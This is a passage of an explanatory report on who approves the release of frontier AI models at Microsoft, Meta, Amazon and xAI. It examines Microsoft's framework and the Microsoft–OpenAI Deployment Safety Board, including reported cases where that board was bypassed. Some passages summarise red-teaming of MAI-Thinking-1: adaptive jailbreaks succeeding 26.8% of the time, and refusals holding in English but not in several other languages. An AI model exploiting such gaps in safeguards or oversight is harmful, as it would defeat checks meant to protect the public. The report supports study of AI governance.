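# Who Signs Off on Safety at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

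## What sign-off authority is and how to tell whether it is independent

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and for deciding whether to develop or release them. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, have each published one under a different title. Sign-off authority is the power to approve, delay or refuse a model's release under such a framework, and the person or group with that power is the decision-holder. All four companies have accepted in writing that some models may be too dangerous to release. Whether any of them would hold a model back depends a good deal on who the decision-holder is and whether that person or group is also responsible for selling the model.

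The four frameworks grew out of voluntary commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks in time for the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In the fourth paragraph of the commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to develop or deploy a model further only if they assess that the risk left after safeguards would stay below thresholds they have set in advance. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy it at all.

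The word "they" there doesn't specify who inside a company makes the assessment. On that point, the signatories promised only to build internal governance, which includes "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". They also promised to be open with the public about how they do this, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. No signatory promised to publish the name or job title of whoever makes the assessment.

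### From test to release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of how a model gets from testing to release. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its Safety and Security chapter for the European Union to give developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Suppose a company has trained a model that might help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Its staff first test the model by giving it exam questions or practical tasks, attacking its safeguards (red-teaming), or running a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. From the results they estimate how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and they express this as a rating, such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a range of numbers. They also compare the model with the company's capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous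 ability that trigger extra safeguards or review.

If the risk looks too high, the company adds mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or giving vetted users access first. Staff then assess the model again, and somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable. Under the Code, that judgement must include a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of what the model can do and users may find ways round the safeguards. If the risk is judged unacceptable, the company withholds or restricts the model and repeats the process.

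The steps before that judgement produce evidence, but the evidence alone doesn't determine the judgement, because there is no agreed figure for how wide the margin should be or how many successful attacks on a safeguard are too many. Two competent people can read the same test results and disagree, and pressure to meet a launch date may influence one of them.

### Who does what

The decision involves five roles. A tester runs the evaluations and writes up the results. An adviser, such as a safety committee, a lawyer or an outside expert, reads the results and recommends what to do. The decision-holder approves, delays or refuses. An overseer, typically a board committee, monitors whether the whole process works but does not rule on each model. An auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, and reports to the overseer.

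The verbs a framework uses are the best guide to a group's role. A committee that "reviews" a release, or that executives "consult" or "inform", is an adviser unless the company states in writing that the committee approves releases. Testers can have a lot of influence without any authority. If they report in writing that a model has crossed a threshold, an executive would find it awkward to launch the model but could still do so.

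In a bank, one group runs the business and takes its risks, another oversees those risks, and auditors check both. Bank supervisors call these the "three lines of defence", in a principle quoted by Better Regulation, a compliance information service. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, defines an independent risk function as one that identifies, measures and monitors risks, recommends ways to control them and reports on them. The definition does not include approving individual deals, so the group that oversees risk need not have the last word. An AI company therefore does not depart from bank practice merely because its head of product signs off on releases. But a bank also has a board that approves how much risk it may run, and people outside the business line who check it against that limit. The comparison supports an AI company's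 arrangement only if the company has people in both of those roles.

### Four questions for any company

An outsider can learn most of what matters about sign-off at a company by asking:

1. *Who decides?* A useful answer is one person or one body. "Leadership" is a poor one, because nobody can tell afterwards which leaders agreed to what.
2. *Does the company name the person or the office?* A job title is enough. From the title an outsider can find out who holds the post and what else that person runs.
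3. *Whom does the decision-holder report to?* The reporting line is the chain of managers above a person, who set that person's pay, budget and tenure.
4. *What happens when the tester and the decision-holder disagree?* A company might let the objection delay the release, send it up to the chief executive or the board, or write it down and go ahead. It might also have no procedure.

The third question concerns independence. A decision-holder is independent of product leadership (the executives responsible for building, shipping or earning money from the models) to the extent that he or she can refuse a release without suffering for it. Outsiders cannot observe that directly, but company documents and press reports contain evidence of several relevant factors.

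Independence depends first on the reporting line. If it runs through the head of product, the person who wants the launch also reviews the performance of the person who could block it. Pay can also compromise independence, since a bonus tied to revenue or launch dates is a reason to approve. Shares create a weaker form of the same incentive, and almost no insider is free of it because technology companies pay senior staff largely in shares. Whoever controls the budget can weaken a safety team without overruling it, by limiting its testers and computing power. Tenure depends on who can remove the decision-holder and whether they must give the board a reason. Access to the board means the right to raise a concern with the directors without going through the chief executive.

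The power to stop a release is different from independence. Someone who has a separate reporting line, protected pay and regular meetings with the board is independent, but without a veto they can only advise. A veto gives its holder little real authority if the head of product can dismiss them next month.

By the strictest standard, no employee of these companies is independent. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, counts a director as independent only if that director has no management responsibilities and is under no undue influence, "internal or external, political or ownership", according to definitions published by the Bank for International Settlements. Executives have management responsibilities, so they fail this test. Independence among executives is therefore a matter of degree, which can be judged by how many of the six checks a decision-holder passes: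 reporting line, pay, budget, tenure, access to the board and the power to stop a release.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since turned parts of the Seoul promise into legal duties, but none of their rules settles who must hold sign-off authority.

The European text goes furthest. In Commitment 8 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues divide responsibility for systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four parts:

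- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board or to another suitable independent body.
- *Ownership*, meaning the management of the risk, belongs to executives who also run the business that creates it. The drafters give the head of research and the head of product as examples.
- *Support and monitoring*, which includes conducting risk assessments, belongs to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who "must not also be responsible" for core business such as research and product development.
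- *Assurance*, the checking of whether all this is adequate, belongs to somebody like a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

These are the lines of defence under other names, with the board on top. The bar on dual roles is the strictest rule in the passage, but it covers only the monitoring executive. Commitment 8 does not assign the release decision to anyone. Under Measure 4.2, signatories promise to proceed with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but the measure does not specify who determines this. On a plain reading, a company could let its head of product sign off on every release over the chief risk officer's objections and still comply with Commitment 8, as long as it could justify the risk as acceptable under its own published criteria.

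A signatory that follows the four-part arrangement is presumed to have met the measure, but signatories may instead divide the responsibilities in another way that suits their structure. The drafters' meaning was still unclear enough in October 2026 that the Commission published a legal analysis of the clause. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this division of responsibilities, where it sees the greatest need for clarification, and includes a checklist for companies.

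The Code includes softer versions of several of the checks on independence. On budget, signatories must ensure that people responsible for risk have the staff, money, information and computing power that the risk calls for. On incentives, the Code only lists examples of a healthy risk culture, such as pay and other incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, room to challenge decisions, and no retaliation against staff who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

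The Code also requires a signatory to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before releasing it, describing how the company decided to proceed and whether input from outsiders informed the decision. The public gets a summary at most, so the AI Office may know who signs off at a company when nobody else outside it does.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon and Microsoft as signatories to the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes a statement in which xAI called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign any of it. Euronews (2025) reported Meta's complaint that the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI".

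Meta refused to sign the Code, but the AI Act still requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A company that stays out of the Code has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office's enforcement of the rules for the most advanced models dates from 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. However, Meta has not promised to divide the responsibility in four or to keep its monitoring executive out of product work.

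In the United States, the states moved first. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, a Californian news site, large developers must write, implement and publish a framework. It must describe, among other things, how they review test results and mitigations as part of the decision to deploy a model, and what internal governance practices they use to implement the framework. Developers can choose these practices themselves. The California Legislature's own analysis says the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the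 law aligns only partially or vaguely with a set of ten principles that includes accountability and governance.

New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments signed by the governor in March 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It copies California's list of topics almost word for word, but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, take in over $500 million a year. Each must file the names of three contacts with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This is the closest the act comes to requiring a company to name who is responsible for safety, but the contacts'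 job is to receive officials' questions, and they need not have any say over releases.

Outside audits are separate from sign-off authority. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that Illinois legislators have written such audits into law and that Meta and xAI accepted them in a White House accord.

New York's penalties may matter more for sign-off than its list of topics. A company commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that writes "our chief AI officer approves every release" therefore gives the attorney general a specific commitment to enforce. A company that writes only that senior staff consider the results gives far less to enforce, so companies have a reason to be vague.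 The main limit on vagueness is the requirement to write "in detail", and no court has yet decided how much detail that means.

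## Microsoft's executive officers and its chief responsible AI officer

At Microsoft, "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)" make the final decision on releasing a high-risk model, according to the February 2026 version of the company's frontier safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework does not give these officers' names, job titles or number. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, reviews changes to the framework before the company adopts them, but the framework does not mention a role for her in approving models.

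The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), has the same clause on who decides, word for word. In the year between the two versions, the EU finished its Code of Practice, California and New York passed their laws, and Microsoft rewrote several other parts of the framework in response.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models Microsoft screens | Any model that a team is optimising for frontier capabilities or that Microsoft expects to have them; any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Any model that falls under frontier rules in laws such as the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
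| Fine-tuned models | No specific rule | Any model, Microsoft's own or another company's, that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original |
| Tracked dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Repeat of in-depth tests | At least every six months | After a material change in the deployed model's risk |
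| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publishing changes | Where appropriate | Within 30 days, if material |
| Who approves a release | Executive officers or their delegates | Executive officers or their delegates |

In September 2026 the company described the revision as a gain in transparency. The changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). That is hard to square with the row on in-depth tests. Under the old text, staff had to repeat those tests on a deployed model every six months, whatever had happened to it in the meantime. Under the new one they repeat them only after a material change, and somebody at Microsoft has to judge what is material. (Microsoft kept the six-monthly repeat of a lighter screening test.)

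The old version covered any model that Microsoft's own staff expected to be unusually capable, so it could include a small, efficient model that no law mentions. The new version relies on legal definitions. Judged by computing power alone, it probably covers more models, because the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. Microsoft's internal practice may already have matched the new text. If so, the company is right that nothing changed, and the 2025 version was misleading.

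### From the risk score to the signature

Microsoft first screens a model with what it calls a leading indicator assessment. Staff test the model on hard benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, several times during training and again before release. If the model shows frontier ability, it gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out its full abilities by, for example, fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or linking several copies. They then rate it low, medium, high or critical for each tracked danger.

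Microsoft bases its ratings on descriptions instead of numbers, which it defends as flexible while the science is young. On biological and similar weapons, a model rates medium if it gives "some assistance" to a specialist with a PhD who is working on a known threat. It rates high if it gives "a meaningful uplift" to somebody with a general science education attempting the same thing. Testers have to judge which description fits a model better, and its release can depend on their judgement. Microsoft has no ratings yet for loss of control or harmful manipulation because it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept, so its executive officers have no published standard for judging a model on either risk.

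If a model rates high or critical, staff add safeguards and rate it again, and they may recommend it for release only once the rating falls to medium or low. Lowering the rating this way is at least plausible for weapons, since a developer can train a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes. It is more awkward for autonomy, because Microsoft rates a model high if it can complete the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of expert humans, which is close to what customers of a coding model are paying for. Microsoft lets staff count safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring, towards the rating, but the staff will know that the ability itself is the product.

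The scores then go to the executive officers with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation has to argue that:

1. the safeguards have brought the model's risk down to low or medium;
2. the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk;
3. the safeguards and documentation will let Microsoft deploy the model "in a secure and trustworthy manner".

All three conditions must hold, so on paper the ceiling rules out a high-risk model regardless of its benefits. Below the ceiling, the weighing of benefits against risks is loosely defined. Microsoft does not specify whose benefits count, so they could be those of hospitals, network defenders or its own shareholders.

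Microsoft also doesn't specify who writes the recommendation, so it could come from the team that built the model. The clause provides only for a document arguing for deployment, so a tester who opposes deployment has no equivalent document to send to the executives. The executives can refuse to approve, but they would be basing that decision on a document written to persuade them to deploy.

Microsoft addresses this problem by requiring its executives to assess whether the people behind the recommendation made a "good faith attempt" to find out the most that the model can do and to reduce its risks. This duty is useful because it gives an executive a reason to ask how hard the testers pushed, how long they had and what they left out, and it makes a careless approval the executive's own failure. But an honest team can be wrong, and an executive who believes that the testers sincerely did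 their best has met the duty even if the tests missed something a rival laboratory would have found.

It is also unclear which models reach the executives. The decision clause, read alone, covers any model with an in-depth assessment. But under Microsoft's threshold tables, a model that rates low or medium from the start can be released under the ordinary requirements of the company's responsible AI rules, and "further review" is only for models that rate high or critical. On that reading, the executives see only models whose ratings had to be brought down. And if a model passes the screening test, it gets no in-depth assessment, so there are no scores to send. Testers, who have no veto, therefore decide which models reach the executives who have one.

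Microsoft also pledges that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until its safeguards are sufficient. Pausing development is a bigger promise than withholding a product, because it means halting a training run that may have cost a lot of money. The executives' written power is to approve or reject a recommendation to deploy, and Microsoft has not stated who could order a halt to training or who decides that a risk cannot be sufficiently mitigated.

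Internal audit and the board of directors sit above the executives. Microsoft places the framework under its general corporate procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight", but gives no detail on how often auditors look or what they report. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee exercises oversight through regular meetings with the company's responsible AI leaders, which the Transparency Report says let directors see progress and include AI in wider discussions of strategy and risk.

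Dissenting employees can use Microsoft's internal reporting channels, anonymously if they prefer, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Microsoft encourages staff to use these channels in the 2026 version, whereas in the 2025 version it only said they could. It does not promise that a report will delay a release.

### Who the executive officers probably are

The most likely candidates are Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. Microsoft says the two jointly lead its Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter to oversee the company's responsible AI work. The council's members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including engineering and sales. RCPmag's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reported that Smith and Scott were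 overseeing the council in May 2023, nearly two years before the framework existed.

If "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program" refers to specific people, they are probably Smith and Scott. This is an inference, because the framework's decision clause does not mention the council or define "Executive Officers". US securities rules use the phrase for a company's president, the heads of its principal divisions or functions, and others who make policy for it. Smith fits this definition as president. Whether Scott does depends on how Microsoft classifies the technology office, and there may be a third person whom outsiders have not identified. The full council is less likely to make these decisions, since it meets only four times a year and would be slow to approve launches.

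Smith oversees Microsoft's legal and policy affairs. He would have to deal with the lawsuits, investigations and complaints from ministers that followed a harmful release, which gives him a reason to refuse that a product chief lacks. His results also do not depend on any one model. But he is not neutral, because part of his job is to speak for the company's expansion. Microsoft's *responsible AI* page lists a September 2026 post by Smith on the company's investment in technology in the Middle East.

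Scott is better placed to read the test results himself and notice when they are insufficient. His job is also to advance the company's technology, and his title includes AI. That puts him close to product leadership, even though a separate chief executive runs the group that builds Microsoft's own frontier models.

A lawyer and a technologist could make a good pair if a release needed both signatures, because either could block it and Smith's caution could check Scott's enthusiasm. If one signature is enough, the pairing is a much weaker safeguard, because a team that wants to launch can ask whichever of the two is more likely to agree. Microsoft has not published which rule applies, or what happens if the two disagree. Both report to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, so he would presumably settle a disagreement.

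The bracketed words "or their delegates" weaken the clause more than the missing names do. Some delegation is inevitable because Microsoft reviews so many products, but the framework doesn't limit who may be a delegate. The officers could hand the decision to Crampton, to a corporate vice president in the legal department, or to one in the group that built the model. In 2026 Microsoft added a requirement to the framework that internal experts "who are independent from the model development team" decide whether to bring in outside testers, but it set no such condition for the person who approves the release.

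Microsoft lists the EU's Code of Practice among its reasons for the 2026 revision, but the revised framework does not say who holds each of the Code's four types of responsibility for systemic risk. A plausible guess is that the board committee handles oversight and internal audit handles assurance. The executive who monitors risk is not allowed to run research or products as well, so that role could belong to Smith or Crampton but would be hard to combine with Scott's job. Microsoft may have told the EU's AI Office privately who holds each responsibility.

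### Natasha Crampton and the Office of Responsible AI

Crampton is a lawyer by training. She leads the Office of Responsible AI, which writes and administers Microsoft's internal rules on AI. According to *Natasha Crampton*, a conference biography from Asia Tech x Singapore, she has served since 2019 as the company's first chief responsible AI officer.

Crampton had been chief responsible AI officer for years when a trade report in April 2026 said Microsoft was appointing its "first". RCPmag gave her the title in May 2023, when it covered her post on Microsoft's policy blog about the company's responsible AI work. Microsoft used the title in September 2024, on an article she wrote with Smith, and she still held the job in September 2026, when she signed the foreword to the Transparency Report. The confusion may have come from a first-person profile, Business Insider's *I'm an attorney who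 became Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer*, whose summary correctly describes Crampton as "Microsoft's first chief responsible AI officer".

Her office has a larger role in ordinary releases than in the framework. It runs the Sensitive Uses programme, which reviews products whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect somebody's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. By Microsoft's count, the programme handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026 and more than 1,900 since 2019. In the same twelve months, staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for a broader pre-release review by governance experts from several teams. These figures do not measure how often a reviewer stopped anything.

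Microsoft describes the office's work largely as "guidance". When the company built Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions using people's own records, the product team identified the risks while "working closely with" the Office of Responsible AI, then designed the safeguards. These descriptions suggest that the office's role is advisory. An adviser with seven years in the role and an extensive set of rules can be hard to ignore, and a product team may treat the office's objection as final in practice, but Microsoft has published nothing that would require it to.

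The framework gives Crampton even less authority. Any change to the company's practices under it "will be reviewed by" her before adoption, which by the same test makes her an adviser there too. The executive officers could still delegate release decisions to her. If they have, she makes those decisions in everyday practice, but Microsoft has not published whether they have.

It is also unclear whom she reports to, since Microsoft's reports and blog posts give her title but not her manager. She signed the foreword to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) below Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president, but signed alone in 2026. Finglobe's *Microsoft’s new responsible tech lead on how to humanize high-speed AI development*, a repost of a news item, identifies Jenny Lay-Flurrie as head of the Trusted Technology Group and as the "new responsible tech lead". The repost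 does not place Crampton in that group, though it would be a natural home for her office, and it is a weak source for anything beyond the headline.

Her legal background, her posts on the policy blog and her joint article with Smith all suggest that she works on Smith's side of the company, away from the engineers. If so, she is independent of the people who build the models but less independent of Smith, who probably approves them. Her pay, budget and job security would then depend on Smith or somebody below him. Nobody outside Microsoft can say whether she could take a concern to the board committee without his agreement, but she probably attends meetings with the committee, since the company says its "responsible AI leaders" meet it regularly.

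### Which models the framework covers, and who builds them

The framework covers frontier models that Microsoft develops itself and models that it has heavily fine-tuned. For another company's model whose training compute is unknown, Microsoft treats fine-tuning as heavy once it exceeds a third of 10²⁵ operations. Most customised models will fall far short of that. The framework doesn't cover other developers' models that Microsoft sells unless Microsoft heavily fine-tunes them. Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI for OpenAI's most advanced models.

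Microsoft AI, led by chief executive Mustafa Suleyman, builds the company's in-house models. Ali Farhadi leads its Superintelligence team, which builds its frontier models. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reported in August that Farhadi described the long-term mission as self-sufficiency, which for Microsoft means relying less on outside models. Neither Suleyman nor Farhadi co-leads the Responsible AI Council, but its members come from all areas of the business, so Microsoft AI is presumably represented.

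Microsoft's likely decision-makers do not include the head of its model group, which counts in the company's favour. That advantage would be lost if the executive officers delegated the decision back to Microsoft AI.

### The release of MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1, a recent in-house model, is one example of how much of this an outsider can check. It is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering, and its developers intended it for mathematics, coding and business use. Microsoft gave selected customers a private preview, then opened a public preview in August 2026.

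Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says that red-teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios in fifteen rounds during the model's development. Attack success in the priority categories fell by roughly 22% between the first measurements and the final candidate. A separate Microsoft unit, the AI Red Team, also tested the model independently alongside outside firms. They found that it provided content in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to provide in English. The developers added more safety training in those languages and closed much of the gap.

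The same report describes structured tests of dangerous capabilities as "out of scope for this release". An in-depth assessment under the framework consists of such tests, which measure what a model could do for a would-be attacker. Microsoft AI did test how well MAI-Thinking-1 refuses requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. But refusal tests don't measure how much a model could help somebody who gets past its refusals, and in the developers' own trials the most elaborate attacks, which adapt to the model's answers, worked 26.8% of the time. Somebody at Microsoft accepted that rate for launch, which was about level with Sonnet 4.6's and better than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

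The public documents do not identify that person. The technical report has no section on governance or approval. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, the short summary for customers, includes no risk rating, does not mention the framework and refers readers to the technical report for safety. Several of its fields, including the one for the acceptable use policy, read "The provider has not supplied this information." The Transparency Report describes the risks Microsoft's teams looked for in MAI-Thinking-1 and the staged release, but names no approver. Its account of two image models, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, is more detailed but does not identify one either, saying that "assessment teams" reviewed the results at every release checkpoint. At these checkpoints, the teams made MAI-Image-1's filters stricter about pictures of children, which also blocked some harmless pictures.

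The approval may be missing because the framework never applied. Microsoft AI reports that the model has about 34.7 billion active parameters, the ones used to process any one token (a word or piece of a word), and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is somewhat below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far below New York's 10²⁶. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and reward, so the true total could be near or above the EU threshold.

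If MAI-Thinking-1 was below the threshold, Microsoft could release it under its ordinary reviews, without sign-off from the executive officers. If it was above the threshold, Microsoft had to run the screening test, but it had to do an in-depth assessment and publish a risk classification only if the test showed frontier ability. It seems more likely that the model was below the threshold. Under the 2025 wording, whether the model needed screening would have depended on whether Microsoft expected it to exceed the existing frontier. Microsoft could have argued that it did not, since human raters preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1.

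Suleyman has argued for more openness than his group's own documents offer. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman thought it was time for the top laboratories to coordinate on safety, and that this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. Microsoft AI plans to extend its training method to "larger scales", so a successor to MAI-Thinking-1 will probably cross the legal thresholds. Microsoft would then have to run its screening test on the model and, if the result led to an in-depth assessment, publish a risk classification. It could do both without disclosing which executive or delegate had approved the release.

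## The Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's in-house models are only part of what it sells. In October 2025 it still called OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, its "frontier model partner" (Microsoft, 2025). The two companies had set up the Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most advanced models before release. In principle this is a stronger check than having executives approve their own company's products, because some of the reviewers don't work for the company that built the model. Former OpenAI insiders have described three occasions in 2022 and 2023 when somebody bypassed the board, tried to bypass it, or misreported its decisions. Public documents do not establish whether the board still meets.

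### From threshold to product

The fullest official account of the safety board is a few paragraphs, dated 26 October 2023, that Microsoft (2023) wrote for the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021, about three years before the Seoul commitments, and says the companies expected to need a thorough review before release "well ahead of regulation".

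The companies first agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crosses one goes to the safety board before its "first release or downstream deployment". OpenAI needs a review before it offers such a model to customers. "Downstream deployment" covers later uses, so on a plain reading Microsoft needs a review before it builds the model into a search engine.

Staff at the two companies then document how they identified, measured and reduced the risks, drawing on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook, and on OpenAI's experience of releasing models. They include the results of adversarial testing and, "as appropriate", of evaluations by outsiders. The safety board's review also covers "model capability discovery", or finding out what a new model can do. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

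Microsoft alone then runs a second review, which covers the product rather than the model, since a product can have safeguards that the model lacks. Its example was Bing Chat, the chatbot it added to its search engine in February 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI tested the underlying model for weaknesses together, and a team of experts then tried to break the chatbot over many rounds before a limited preview. The developers added content filters, standing instructions to the model, links to sources and a cap on conversation length, because long exchanges tended to drift.

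OpenAI has no stated role in this second review, so its formal say over Microsoft's use of GPT-4 came through the safety board and any contractual rights it had.

### Members, votes and veto

Microsoft did not tell the British government who sat on the safety board, who chaired it or how many members each company appointed. It also did not describe a voting rule or the joint thresholds. Microsoft's own framework has public thresholds, so outsiders can argue about whether a model has crossed one, but they cannot do this for the joint thresholds.

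The board's power depends on its voting rule. Suppose each company has the same number of members. If a release needs everyone's agreement, either company can block the other's launch. If it needs only a majority, a split along company lines produces a tie, and someone must have decided beforehand whether a tie approves or blocks the release. If the members only advise, each company's executives make their own decisions, and the two chief executives have to negotiate any objection from the other company.

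Microsoft uses the word "review" for the safety board's work, which usually describes an adviser's role. People inside OpenAI said the board "approved" some features and not others, and that releasing something without its approval was a breach. They seem to have understood its approval as a requirement, though a company can treat a committee's approval as required for years without giving the committee any power to enforce a refusal.

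The safety board does have one advantage over Microsoft's executive officers, because neither chief executive has power over all its reviewers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cannot dismiss Microsoft's reviewers or set their pay or budget, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has no such power over OpenAI's. Each reviewer presumably still answers to their own company's chief executive.

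### What each company stood to gain

That freedom matters less if both chief executives want the same launch. In January 2023, shortly before Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, Brad Smith sent Microsoft's directors a memo about the company's investment in OpenAI. The memo projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative $13 billion, according to GeekWire, which covered the trial where the memo came up.

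Smith is also one of the two people most likely to approve high-risk models under Microsoft's own framework. No public evidence shows that he sat on the joint safety board. But the memo weakens the idea that his legal job shields him from commercial pressure, because he was the executive who told the directors how much OpenAI might earn Microsoft.

A Microsoft reviewer who held back an OpenAI model would have delayed income for Microsoft. An OpenAI reviewer who held back a Microsoft product would have angered the company that supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing power. Either could still have had good reasons to object. If an OpenAI model misbehaved inside Bing, news coverage would name Microsoft, and if Microsoft launched too early, users might blame OpenAI's model. The companies also competed for users, since Bing Chat and ChatGPT did similar things.

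So the check should have been strongest when only one company gained from a launch, and weakest for a release like GPT-4, which promised to make money for both. But a rival may also raise a safety objection for commercial reasons. If each company had a veto, either could have used it to slow the other down, which may be one reason to keep the voting rule private.

### The Bing test in India

In 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested a version of it on Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

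The test had become public in June 2024, when the New York Times published the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but the company later told the newspaper that it had mixed Bing's results with output from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Microsoft acknowledged that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and said that approval came later.

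The basic fact is therefore no longer disputed, but its seriousness is. In Microsoft's favour, search companies constantly run small experiments on a fraction of their users, and an engineer might not think of one as a "deployment". However, the people in India were members of the public using an unreleased model, and the review was meant to find out what such a model might do before the public used it. Approval after the test could confirm that no harm had resulted, but by then it was too late to prevent any.

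The lapse is also a reason for caution about Microsoft's official description. When the company told the British government in October 2023 that it had "exercised this review process" on GPT-4, it did not mention that one of its teams had earlier skipped the process with a version of the same model. A reader would have concluded that the safety board reviewed GPT-4 before any member of the public used it.

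The complaint against Altman is separate, and it holds only if he knew of the test when he was briefing the directors. Even if he didn't, the design had a weakness: OpenAI's directors were supposed to oversee safety, but they seem to have had no direct contact with the safety board and relied on the chief executive for news of it.

### Three enhancements to GPT-4

The second episode shows the same weakness. In winter 2022, according to the summary of Hagey's book, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

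Al-Sibai reported in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey based her account on dozens of interviews with insiders. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #12* that anonymous sources had confirmed the core of his own earlier account, and he judged Hagey's version the best-researched so far. This is some corroboration, but Mowshowitz had defended the directors from the start. Toner had also taken a side. She voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and a false statement by him about safety approvals would help to justify that vote.

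Altman may have believed what he told the directors. A subordinate could have given him the wrong list, or the safety board could have approved two of the enhancements with conditions still to meet. The safety board's record of its decisions would show which account is right, but neither company has made it public.

OpenAI's general answer to the former directors is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI pointed to this conclusion that May, when Toner gave her account in a public interview covered by Fortune (2024).

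But the firm's finding and Toner's account can both be true. A director who discovers that the chief executive misreported safety approvals can lose trust in him without believing the product is dangerous. The finding also does not establish how many enhancements the safety board had approved, so it addresses a broader charge than Toner's.

### GPT-4 Turbo and Mira Murati's testimony

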